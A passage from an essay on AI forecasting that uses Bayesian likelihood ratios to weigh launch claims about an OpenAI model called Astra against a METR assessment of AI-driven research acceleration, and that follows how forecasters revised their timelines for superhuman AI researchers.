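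His words may still justify a ratio slightly above one, because he had seen Astra do work that no benchmark covers. But other statements from the launch were more informative. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, which is useful to anyone whose forecast depends on computing power. OpenAI also said that Astra could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, which customers could soon check.

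Even someone who believed Brockman completely would have no reason to raise q for HLMI, because Astra can't wire a house.

### An assessment that revealed something new

METR's assessment had a much greater effect on forecasters. On August 16, the AI Futures Project described its timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as only slightly shorter than before. By November 10, its forecasters had both Brockman's declaration and METR's findings to consider. They moved their forecast for superhuman AI researchers to 2027, and Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest influence. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

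Outsiders could not have worked out METR's conclusion from public scores. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes data on each stage of training and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR also had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was fairly unlikely to report one if the evidence was weak.

The AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration below 4%. At 4%, the odds against it are 24 to 1, so METR's report would need a likelihood ratio above 24 to make such an acceleration more likely than not. That is a high bar for an estimate whose authors would not have been surprised by a true overall figure of 1.3. A likelihood ratio of ten would raise the probability from 4% to 29%. A forecaster who ends up much higher has to believe either that METR's evidence is stronger than this or that 4% was too low.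 The second is plausible, since a model can easily be wrong about an event to which it assigns a 4% chance.

Someone who already gave the acceleration an 80% chance would move to 98% on the same evidence. Mowshowitz is roughly in this position, because he had already made the major changes to his forecast. He argues that outsiders should have guessed what the secret evidence was like, because people inside the laboratories had been saying loudly that it was alarming. But many of those people probably expected rapid progress before they joined, so METR's change of mind is better evidence.

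The assessment hardly changes q for superhuman AI researchers, because METR understood that AI could not yet take over the central steps of model training. It does change the curve in the second half of the formula, which covers the years ahead.
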